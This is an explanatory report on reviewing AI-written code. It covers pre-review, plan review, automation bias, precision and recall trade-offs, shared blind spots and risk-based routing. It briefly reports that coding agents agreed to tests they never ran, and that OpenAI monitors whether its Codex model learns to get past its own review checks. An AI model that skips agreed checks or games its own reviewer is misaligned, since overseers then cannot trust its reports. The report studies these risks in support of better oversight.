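The researchers listed 14 changes to workflow or organisation and asked people to pick the two most helpful. This table shows the ones that most directly affect how a code change reaches its reviewer, and how each could save the reviewer time.

| Practice | Had used it or seen it used | Among their two most helpful | What the reviewer no longer has to do |
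|---|---|---|---|
| Author checks the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | Report faults the author could have found |
| Author gives the intent and main decisions | 36% | 26% | Work out what the change is for |
| Team writes down unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% | Explain the same convention again |
| Change must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | Read a version that will soon change |
| System blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | Untangle several changes at once |

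#### Pre-review

*Pre-review* means that the author or an AI tool checks a change before another person reviews it. One version, in which authors run an AI reviewer on their own changes before submitting them, also came first in a separate ranking of ways to use AI in review. In that ranking, 69% of respondents had used it or seen it used.

Pre-review helps mainly by reducing the number of review rounds. A reviewer who can do 10 reviews a day can't keep up with 8 new changes a day if one in five comes back after each round. If pre-review cuts that to one in ten, the reviewer does about 8.9 reviews a day, and a change spends an average of one day in total waiting for review or being reviewed, excluding the time its author spends fixing it.

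One engineering manager interviewed asks everyone to run the team's review agent before opening a pull request, then runs it again to see whether they did. Another interviewee found changes impossible to review once agents had commented all over them, which suggests running the agent privately and submitting the corrected version.

Pre-review adds to independent review but does not replace it, and the two are easy to confuse in statistics. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.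 A team that wants a defensible record should label the two kinds of checking separately.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-access scheme at Meta that let authors merge some changes after an AI-assisted self-review, without a colleague looking first. Developers later reverted 0.33% of these changes, against 0.17% of ordinary ones, though Meta traced no defects to the self-reviewed changes. The groups aren't comparable, because teams opted in and the changes had to pass automated screening. Still, one would expect screening to lower the revert rate.

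#### A statement of intent

A description of what changed differs from the reason for changing it. Maddila and colleagues give the example of a five-second timeout on a call to another service. The summary is that the developer added a timeout, while the intent is to stop the application from hanging when the other service doesn't respond. A reviewer needs to know the intent to judge whether five seconds is the right limit, or whether a timeout is the right remedy.

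One manager at the company Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied asks developers to write a plan that gives the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the change. For the overtime rule, the plan might name the clause in the labour agreement, the employees it covers and what should happen at midnight. The reviewer can then look for each of these in the code and notice anything else the agent has added. The plan also starts a traceable record by linking the requirement to the work.

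Meta's system automates part of this comparison. One model infers the intent from the developer's conversation with the agent and from linked documents, without access to the code. Another describes what the code does, without access to the developer's description. A third scores the gap between the two from 0 to 100. Across successive versions of a change, developers who saw the score reduced the gap by 5.76 points more than developers who did not. The benefit is plausible but unproven, because developers chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and the result was significant on one statistical test but not on another.

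#### Team knowledge, readiness and size

Much of what reviewers know isn't written down, such as why the payroll module rounds as it does. An agent can't follow a convention it can't find, so it breaks the convention again in the next change. If the convention is written down, both the agent that drafts the code and the tool that reviews it can use it. But one interviewee found that agents applied some written decisions more strictly than the team had intended, which created work instead of saving it. It helps to record the reason for a rule and its exceptions.

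A readiness rule keeps a change away from human reviewers until, for example, the build passes and the author has dealt with the AI tool's comments. Without one, a reviewer may carefully read the first of ten versions. Some interviewees apply the rule informally by ignoring any change whose build has failed.

Fewer people chose size limits, perhaps because they are less familiar. A limit on lines alone can make review worse if authors meet it by splitting one change into fragments that make no sense separately, each with its own wait and round of tests. Splitting helps when it separates work that needs different kinds of checking. If an agent renames a field in 40 files and also alters the overtime rule, the author can submit the renaming first, with tests to show that nothing else changed, and then submit the rule change as a short second change for the reviewer to read closely.

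#### What the ratings can't establish

Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that developers reporting a practice as helpful doesn't show that it works. People can misjudge their own speed, and a survey about reviewing will naturally favour practices that move work from reviewers to authors, as most of those in the table do. Moving that work saves time overall only if the author can find a fault faster than the reviewer can. That's likely when the author knows the code, and much less likely when the author has never read it.

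A company could test a rule by introducing it to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing them with the other teams on the hours authors and reviewers spend, the waiting times and the faults that turn up later. Nobody in the study ran such a trial.

### Do reviewers elsewhere want the same things?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that other reviewers make similar demands in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 people in 31 countries about pull requests written largely by AI. They recruited many of the respondents through open-source projects. Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% want the tests to pass and 56.9% want a clear description or intent. If an AI-written description is vague or generic, 64.9% put off or skip the review. About half do the same for very large, undivided changes and for changes to the program's behaviour that include no tests.

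These percentages can't be compared directly with the company's, because Rahman and colleagues let people choose as many answers as they liked. Passing tests ranked first in their survey, while readiness rules ranked fifth at the company, possibly because most changes there already go through automatic builds. Open-source reviewers also deal with strangers who may disappear after submitting a change, and 41.8% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code.

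Many of the developers wanted more than passing tests before accepting a refactoring (a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged). If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a human-written refactoring without further explanation, but only 19.7% would do so for an AI-written one. The questions about AI always came second and were worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller. The caution is still reasonable, given the limits of tests.

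Respondents therefore wanted evidence suited to the change. This might be a trial run and rollback instructions for a change to a database's structure, or a check with a screen reader for an accessibility feature. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a change looks finished but its purpose, evidence or owner is missing.

In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported, 67% of respondents had seen pull requests grow, close to the 60% at the single company. The survey's sponsor, the vendor CodeRabbit, gains if buyers believe that human reviewers can't cope, so its figures are most useful where they match independent ones.

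Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system. If that is typical, reviewers are turning to questions of design without the information to answer them, which makes team knowledge and written explanations of a change's intent more valuable.

### How reviewers ration their attention

Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that 57% of the developers they surveyed choose which parts of a change to concentrate on, and 36% estimate the risk to decide how closely to read. Across changes, 41% take a quick look and then either review in depth, wait for the author or skip the change. Forty percent sort their queue by importance or by where they can contribute most, and 30% have narrowed the part of the codebase they cover. About a third give review more time. When developers ranked these methods, none came out clearly ahead.

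Reviewers need a way to tell which changes are risky so they can focus on those. They used to read a trusted colleague's work more lightly, but AI drafting has made trust in the author a less reliable guide. One interviewee now checks every change as closely as she would an intern's, because she can't tell how much of it the colleague wrote or read. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

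Software can suggest which parts of a code change to review, but not yet reliably enough for reviewers to skip the rest. Meta's system picks out the parts that most need a person's attention. On 208 changes with known problems, at least one of its top five suggestions fell on a real defect in only about 10% of the changes, compared with 3% for the company's earlier AI reviewer. The new system used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may do better.

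Of the developers surveyed, 38% hold back comments on less serious points, which also affects the review record. A reviewer who does this may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment. That may account for some of the silent approvals at the company that doubled its output, where each reviewer's load also doubled. A one-line note would show how closely the reviewer read each part: "Read the rounding rule and its tests; skimmed the renamed files." It takes a few seconds to write, and a later investigator can see from it which parts nobody examined closely.

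### Where to place the checks

Most of these practices move a check earlier. How early it should come depends on how often the AI gets each step right and how long a person needs to check it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the study of GitHub developers, provides a simple model of this choice.

In the model, a person spends *t* minutes instructing the AI and checking its work on a step, and the AI succeeds with probability *q*. If it fails, they try again. The expected time for one step is therefore *t* ÷ *q*. With a check after every step, the total is the sum of these:

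t₁ ÷ q₁ + t₂ ÷ q₂ + t₃ ÷ q₃.

The alternative is to let the AI run through all the steps and check only the last result. One failure anywhere spoils the whole chain, so the expected time is

t₃ ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × q₃).

Suppose an agent plans a change, writes the code and writes the tests, and each check takes 10 minutes.

| Chance that each step is right | Check after every step | One check at the end |
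|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 70% | 43 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 80 minutes |

In a three-step chain, a single check at the end takes less work as long as each step succeeds more than about 58% of the time. With ten steps, the threshold rises to about 77%, because a longer chain has more places to fail.

The order of the work also matters. Demirer and colleagues consider a ten-step job in which AI always succeeds at five steps and nearly always fails at the other five, so a person does those by hand. Each manual step takes 5 minutes, and checking the AI's work takes 1 minute. If the two kinds of step alternate, each AI step needs its own check and the job takes 30 minutes. If the five AI steps come together, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 minutes.

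In code review, the final check often takes longer when more work came before it, which undermines the case for a single late check. If the reviewer needs 30 minutes to read the plan, code and tests at the end, the late check takes an expected 41 minutes even at 90% reliability, compared with 33 for checking along the way. One check at the end saves time when the reviewer can judge the result without retracing the steps, for instance by running a thorough set of tests that someone else wrote.

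#### Checking the plan before the code exists

The same formulas show when to read a plan first. Doing so reduces the expected checking time if

time to check the plan < chance the plan is wrong × (time to check the code ÷ chance the code is right when the plan is).

Suppose the code takes 40 minutes to check and is right 80% of the time when the plan is sound. Getting correct code from a sound plan then takes an average of 40 / 0.8 = 50 minutes of checking. If one plan in five is wrong, reading the plan first saves time as long as it takes less than 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes. A five-minute reading cuts the expected total from 62.5 minutes to about 56. The limit falls to 2.5 minutes if only one plan in twenty is wrong, or if one in five is wrong but the code takes only 10 minutes to check. In either case, a five-minute reading wastes time. It is worth checking the plan separately when the change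 is large or the agent is likely to misunderstand it.

The model assumes that every check catches every failure, but a reviewer looking at finished code may miss a mistaken premise, especially if the agent's tests share it. That favours checking the plan. But the model also restarts the whole chain after a failure, while a real team would usually keep a sound plan and repair the code, so a late check wastes less than the formula implies. The model also leaves out the time an extra checkpoint can leave the agent idle until the reviewer is free.

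In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tested a more careful form of plan review. Sixteen people, most of them working developers, each planned two new features for a bookmark manager. For one feature they used a coding agent's ordinary planning mode, which presents its plan as text in a chat. For the other they used Waypoint, which separates the agent's assumptions, its main decisions and the tests the result must pass, so the reviewer can challenge each one in place.

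Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the agent's revision time. Reviewers used Waypoint's structure to ask for more tests or evidence (20 requests, against 6 without it) and to correct or add required behaviour (15 against 7). The researchers had agents carry out all 32 plans and traced the commitments reviewers had added. With Waypoint, 31 of 33 reached the finished work, compared with 11 of 18 under ordinary planning. Most of the seven lost under ordinary planning were tests or other checks that the agent had agreed to but never performed.

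Better review may be only part of the reason. Waypoint also instructed the agent to work through the agreed criteria and record evidence for each, which would help even if the reviewer had added nothing unusual. Every version of both features, including 16 that agents built without a plan, passed the researchers' tests of required behaviour, so the gain was in matters those tests didn't cover. For example, one version planned in the ordinary way passed even though the agent had left out the web and mobile parts. The participants never reviewed the finished code, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra ten minutes spent on the plan would save as much time later.

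People can also approve a plan without reading it. Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six of them skimmed plans, limited their time on them or approved them with little scrutiny. One had got into the habit of pressing Enter at every confirmation request. In the experiment, reviewers made no request or comment in seven of the 32 planning sessions. Those using Waypoint were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan they had just approved.

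## What happens when a person reviews after an AI reviewer

By the time a person opens a code change, an AI tool has often commented on it. The comments may point the person to faults they would have missed, or the person may rely on them instead of looking for faults themselves. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 46% of developers worried about overreliance on AI, the one severe problem for which they reported no helpful strategy. In an earlier survey, in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer feared that reviewers would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

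### Reviewers looked where the AI had looked

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. The study used 12 small programs, six in Java and the same six in Python, with 48 planted faults in total. About 70% of the faults made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave wrongly.

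The developers did 24 reviews alone and 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. For another 24, the researchers wrote a review that listed every planted fault, had GPT-4 rephrase it, and told the developers that an AI tool had produced it.

| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
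| Of these, issues the developer kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the finished review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews led developers to produce longer reviews but did not help them find more of the planted faults. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues that GPT-4 and the developers had found, and they rated GPT-4's additional issues as the least serious. GPT-4 also missed some serious faults, including a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal.

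On average, GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted faults. If developers using those reviews had also searched as well as they did alone, when they found about 50%, and independently of GPT-4, the combined total would have been roughly 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). Instead, developers with GPT-4's reviews found about half. Either they searched less, or GPT-4 mostly found the same easy faults that people find anyway.

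Developers seem to have searched less when they started from GPT-4's review, judging by where they left comments. Each developer commented on about as many lines as they did without an AI review, but different developers tended to choose the same lines. Their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 when they worked alone. This overlap makes it less useful to assign two people to a change, because the second reviewer is less likely to look anywhere new.

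None of the differences in time was statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI review slows people down, but it also gives no sign that it saves time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but that matters less because the complete review stood in for a far better tool. Developers accepted everything in that review and still took as long as the others, apparently because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 when working alone.

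Comments from people can steer a reviewer in the same way. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli gave 85 developers a change to review, with or without a colleague's existing comments. According to Tufano and colleagues' summary, the comments helped reviewers notice particular kinds of bug they would otherwise have missed. For example, a comment about a missing null check may remind the reviewer to look for others. This benefit depends on the earlier reviewer having picked the right thing to comment on.

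### Complex code and crowded screens

The programs that Tufano and colleagues used were short and needed no specialist knowledge. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, reviewers accepted incorrect proposed revisions significantly more often when the surrounding code was complex. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, either correct or incorrect, which they could accept or reject. Whether the revision was labelled as coming from a person or an AI tool made no detectable difference.

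Accepting a wrong revision is a commission error, whereas the developers who started from GPT-4's review mostly made omission errors. The finding is awkward for reviewers because a check by someone who isn't relying on the tool is most useful for complex changes.

Meta measured the effect on review time at a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and proposes code to address it. In a randomised trial in late 2024, reviewers who saw these proposals spent 6.7% longer looking at each change, and changes spent 5.5% longer in review. The delay grew with the number of proposals on the screen, even when nobody accepted or rejected them. Meta withdrew the feature, collapsed the proposals so that reviewers saw them only on request, and found no significant slowdown in a new trial.

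The proposals were meant for authors, so reviewers had little to gain from reading them. Comments that point out faults might be worth reading. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two AI review tools in their normal work. One presented a finished review at the start, and the other answered questions on demand. The developers generally preferred the first, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preference is a weak guide here, because the developers in the GPT-4 experiment kept nearly all of its comments but found no more planted faults than without them.

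### A million reviewed pull requests

Experiments like these involve dozens or hundreds of people working on set tasks. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects on GitHub between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into three periods. In the first, no generative AI took part in review. The second began when a language model first commented on a change, and the third began when an AI agent first did. An agent can also look through the project and run programs before it comments.

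Speed was measured in days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand lines changed. The projects fell into three groups by how they had adopted AI review.

| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Before AI (days per 1,000 lines) | Change by the agent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Slowly at first, then quickly once agents arrived | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |
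| Quickly, from the first language models | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |

In the two groups that got faster, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents were quicker than reviews by people alone.

Part of this gain may come from dividing waiting time by the size of the change. If a change of 100 lines and a change of 1,000 lines both wait two days for a decision, the small one is recorded as 20 days per thousand lines and the large one as 2. In the two faster groups, agents tended to review larger changes. But reviews that agents began were also less likely to last more than two days, a measure that ignores size, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

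In 75% to 95% of the agent-led reviews, the agent inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. Zhong and colleagues quote a reviewer who approved a bug fix after admitting they couldn't reproduce the bug. Zhong and colleagues see the summary as a useful starting point, but this pattern could equally reflect automation bias. The records can't show which, because they don't include what people read. These reviews would also count as substantive, so the number of silent approvals is a less useful warning sign when agents review first.

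When a person commented first and a language model joined later, reviews were slower than human-only ones, and people wrote a median of four comments instead of two. The AI tool may have caused the extra time and comments, or people may have called on it for changes they were already arguing about.

The paper also reports that review quality did not improve, and that most kinds of AI-assisted review were worse than human-only review. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by counting "review smells", which are habits associated with poor review, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. They did not count bugs, so the result doesn't show that more bugs got through. Nearly all the increase in smells came from one, "Review Buddies", which applies when the same reviewer examines at least half of an author's pull requests. A tool that reviews every change in a project meets that definition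 automatically, so the count would have risen even if the tool were excellent. Depending on a single AI reviewer may well narrow what a team notices, though.

### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of a checker's flags that are real problems, and *recall* is the share of real problems that it flags. A checker that raises more flags usually has higher recall and lower precision. Suppose 10 out of 100 changes have a serious defect, and a person needs 15 minutes to check whether a flag is right.

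| | Broad tool | Strict tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes flagged | 8 | 6 |
| Sound changes flagged | 18 | 3 |
| Precision | 31% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Time spent checking flags | 6.5 hours | 2.25 hours |
| Part of that time spent on false alarms | 4.5 hours | 0.75 hours |
| Defects among the unflagged changes | 2 in 74 | 4 in 91 |

The broad tool finds two more defects but takes another 4.25 hours, or a little over two hours per additional defect. That time is worth spending if a missed defect would take a week to fix.

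The comparison assumes that people check every flag with the same care. More than two in three of the broad tool's flags are wrong, and a reviewer who learns this will start to dismiss them. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a quarter of the real defects it flags, the broad tool catches six, the same number as the strict tool with every flag checked. If the reviewer dismisses more than a quarter, the broad tool catches fewer defects than the strict one, despite its better recall. Real tools can be this noisy. In a study that *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes, 17 professional developers tried an early AI security checker on their own companies' code and found only 18% of its alerts useful without significant problems.

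The best figures for current models come from *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed the project's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of the labels. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

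Depending on the model and the setting, the AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, caught 29 of the 55 wrong changes at medium effort and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Each review cost about 9 cents and took under a minute. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests fails the stricter ones. At that rate, 600 changes would include 100 wrong ones, and Opus would flag about 53 of them along with 29 correct changes. Its precision would be about 65% and its recall 53%, close to those of the strict tool in the example.

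These figures may understate how well the reviewers did. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have included the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so accepting them could have been reasonable. An AI model made that judgement and no person has confirmed it. The sample was also deliberately hard. It contained only mistakes that ordinary tests had missed, though these are the ones a team most needs its reviewers to catch.

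More effort improved recall without much loss of precision. Opus caught 11 more wrong changes at medium effort than at low, with no additional false alarms. High effort caught only one more than medium. A team can therefore sometimes improve recall without losing precision by spending a few more cents on each review.

### How OpenAI tuned its reviewer

OpenAI faced this choice when it built a code reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they put precision ahead of recall, because developers stop using a checker that is slow or noisy. They judged each possible comment by its expected value:

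P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm,

where P is the probability that the comment is right or wrong. Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worth showing:

(cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm sets the team back the equivalent of another 10 through interruption and lost trust. If catching the fault saves an hour, the tool should comment only when the fault is at least 36% likely to be real (25 ÷ 70). If catching it saves ten hours, 4% is enough (25 ÷ 610). In the earlier example, if the broad tool flags everything the strict one does, two of its 17 additional flags are real defects, or 12%. Those 17 flags are worth showing to a team that works on payroll calculations, where a mistake takes days to unwind,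 but not to one that maintains an internal dashboard. For the same reason, OpenAI lets its users adjust the balance between missed defects and false alarms with written instructions.

Earlier tools had access to only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the code around them. When the company let GPT-5 read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues (higher recall) and raised fewer false alarms (higher precision). Training it specifically for review helped further.

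OpenAI used a different design for checking code during training, when a model's answers are scored automatically. An oversensitive checker does little harm there because no one has to read what it flags. The training checker also has access to extra information about the task, while a reviewer at work often has to infer the developer's intent.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day and every pull request at OpenAI. Authors at the company changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. That figure is a rough measure of precision, since an author may ignore a real fault or make a harmless change just to resolve the comment. It doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out faults the tool missed. OpenAI also reports that fewer merged changes have needed later bug fixes, but gives no numbers.

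GitHub came to a similar view from its own product. It aimed for thoroughness when it began building its Copilot reviewer in 2024, but found that developers valued a small number of important comments more, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. Agreement between two large vendors is good evidence of what developers will tolerate, but weaker evidence of what catches the most defects, particularly since a reviewer that comments less will more often leave a change with no comments. Trębacz and colleagues call this a serious risk because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

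### Shared blind spots

How much a human review adds depends on how many of the defects missed by the AI the person catches. Suppose the AI reviewer misses 20% of defects and the person, working alone, misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the person misses 30% of the defects that got past the AI, so 6% of all defects get past both (0.2 × 0.3). If the person instead misses 60% of the defects that got past the AI, 12% get past both. If the person misses all of them, the human review catches nothing new and 20% get past both.

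The AI and the person can miss the same defect because it is hard for any reviewer to see. If someone misread a labour agreement, for instance, nothing in the overtime code would show the mistake. They can also miss the same defect because the person looked only where the AI had commented, as developers tended to do in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Presenting the AI's comments differently might help with the second kind of miss, but it can't make a hard defect easier to see. Review records don't show how often both reviewers miss the same defect, so a team would have to estimate this by auditing changes that both had passed.

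#### Agents that review their own code

Coinciding errors are a greater danger when the same AI model writes and reviews the code. Suppose an agent assumes that a night shift belongs entirely to the day on which it starts. It writes the overtime rule and the tests on that assumption, then finds in review that they agree. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that such a reviewer can only check the code against itself. As two checkers' errors become more alike, the share of defects that both miss approaches the share that one would miss alone. The paper suggests using an outside reference, such as a written specification of what should happen at midnight.

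This arrangement is common. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review. In 208,145 of them, at least one AI reviewer came from the same product as the agent that wrote the code. But in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which covers popular GitHub projects, agents were the only recorded reviewers for 59% of the agent-written pull requests that had any review, although a maintainer may have read some of them without commenting.

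OpenAI's Codex uses one underlying model to write code and to review it, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get past its own checks. Pull request authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments when Codex had written the entire pull request, compared with 53% when a human had written it. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share in human-written code, and its results on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computing time. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. The gaps are small, but shared blind spots would produce gaps in the same direction. The test could also understate the problem because it used only bugs already found, which excludes any that both the AI and people missed.

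The easiest way to separate reviewing from writing is to start the review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and scored reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall. All the scores were low. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for reviewing twice in the original session and 27.1% for reviewing once there. The difference between the new session and the single review was not significant. A new session therefore seems worthwhile for a repeat review, but its advantage over a single self-review is still in doubt.

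Using a different company's model might reduce shared errors further, though less than one would hope. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. In the paper's own comparison, two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, so running a model again turns up new comments, though not all of them will be correct.

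Shen and colleagues found that a model's apparent memory of the right answer was associated with more lenient reviews. Opus could reproduce much of the official Django fix from memory for many of the problems. Reviews that appeared to rely on such a memory accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% for the other reviews. Perhaps a change that resembles a familiar fix looks right, or perhaps those changes were harder to judge.

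### Remedies and what they cost

For an idea of the costs, suppose that reviewing a change without AI takes 20 minutes, so 100 changes take about 33 hours.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect a change themselves before they see the AI's comments. The study did not test that order, but its results support the idea, since developers who started without AI comments looked in more varied places. The simplest way to do this is for the review tool to hide the AI's comments until the reviewer has entered a provisional verdict and any concerns. Meta's trial suggests that hiding AI material behind a click needn't slow anyone down.

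The main drawback is that the person does a full review every time. Checking the strict tool's flags afterwards adds up to 2.25 hours per 100 changes, or about 7%, and checking the broad tool's adds up to 6.5 hours, or 20%. The true figures are lower because the reviewer will already have found some of the same faults. The team also loses any time it was saving by letting the AI go first. In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, that saving may have come from people no longer inspecting the code, in which case making them judge first would remove it. The method is therefore hard to justify for every change, but easier for complex or dangerous ones, where reviewers are most likely to accept bad advice.

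Judging first also improves the record. An investigator can see from the dated verdict what the person found without help. The team can compare the two sets of findings to learn whether its reviewers tend to catch what its AI tool misses.

#### Showing evidence beside each flag

A reviewer who reads the flag "shifts crossing midnight may be miscounted" still has to work out whether it is true. This takes much less time if the flag comes with a failing test, such as one in which a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 produces six hours' pay. If evidence of this kind cut the checking time from 15 minutes to 5 per flag, the broad tool's 26 flags would take 2.2 hours per 100 changes, about as long as the strict tool's nine flags take without it. The team could then have the broad tool's higher recall without spending more time on review.

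The evidence has to be something the reviewer can run or look up. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate instructions can lead a model to criticise correct code, or to defend a wrong decision with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached that decision. A well-written explanation beside a flag may therefore make a reviewer more likely to accept a mistake. Even a failing test can mislead if the AI has misunderstood what the code should do, so the reviewer still needs to check that the expected result is right.

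Showing evidence beside each flag mainly helps reviewers avoid commission errors, such as accepting a flag that is wrong. It gives them no reason to look at the lines the AI passed over, and a screen full of test results may draw more attention to the flagged ones. A tool could reduce that risk by also listing what it did not examine, such as "did not run the payroll export".

#### Requiring a reason for acceptance

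A team can also require reviewers to write down why they accepted a change or dismissed a flag. At one minute per change, this adds 1.7 hours per 100 changes, or 5%. An outsider can later examine the reason, which an approval alone doesn't record.

It is less certain that asking for a reason makes people think harder. The reviewer who could not reproduce the bug but found the fix reasonable gave an honest reason and still approved the change. People can also have an AI tool write their reasons. A narrower question, such as "Which input did you try that the AI reviewer didn't mention?", is harder to answer automatically. Answering it truthfully requires trying another input, which will take more than a minute.

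#### Warnings and labels

Warnings take almost no effort to add, but the evidence that they work is poor. *Helpful or Harmful?* describes an experiment in which 76 people used a version of ChatGPT that researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, an insecure way of protecting passwords. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompt overcame people's over-reliance on the chatbot.

Labelling code as AI-written does not appear to make reviewers more careful either. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with planted faults, developers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but did not examine it more closely. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), participants each rated four pieces of code, which were labelled with the author's seniority (junior or principal engineer) and whether the author had used AI.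 Only the stated seniority biased the ratings. A team that wants reviewers to judge code on its merits might do better to hide the author's job title. The AI label can still be worth keeping for anyone who later investigates a failure.

#### Testing a remedy

Rahman and colleagues called in October 2026 for controlled studies of automation bias in code review and of which evidence helps reviewers. A large company could run one on its own changes. It would plant harmless copies of real past defects in test changes and keep only those that its AI reviewer fails to flag. It would then randomly decide whether each reviewer sees the AI's comments before or after giving a verdict. If reviewers find 50% of these defects when they see the comments first and 70% when they give their verdict first, the company would need about 93 defects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.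 At 20 minutes a review and one defect per change, the trial would take about 62 hours of reviewers' time.

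## Letting low-risk changes through without a human reviewer

Unlike the remedies so far, *risk-based routing* doesn't require a person to read every change. A company estimates how much harm each change could do and uses that to decide how much human review it gets, if any. The company that doubled its output began doing this when it let some changes be approved automatically. Meta has gone much further and has described its methods in a series of papers, the latest from July 2026.

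### What Meta's risk score predicts

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a change will cause a severe incident after it is merged into the main code. ("Diff" is Meta's word for a pull request.) Severe incidents include the failure of a product's core functions and serious problems with privacy, security or billing. The score doesn't measure code quality or even correctness, since many bugs never cause a severe incident.

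Meta developed the score to relax its code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when engineers could not release changes. At one stage, experts listed the risky parts of the codebase and Meta froze every change that touched them, even changes that only edited a comment. According to Meta (2025), during one partner event in 2024 the score allowed engineers to release more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked.

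*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains how the score works. An older version uses logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a change and combines them into a probability. The facts include how many lines and files the change alters, its author's experience, whether the same files have caused incidents before, and whether a critical service depends on them. The formula can't take the code itself as input, so the researchers trained language models that can.

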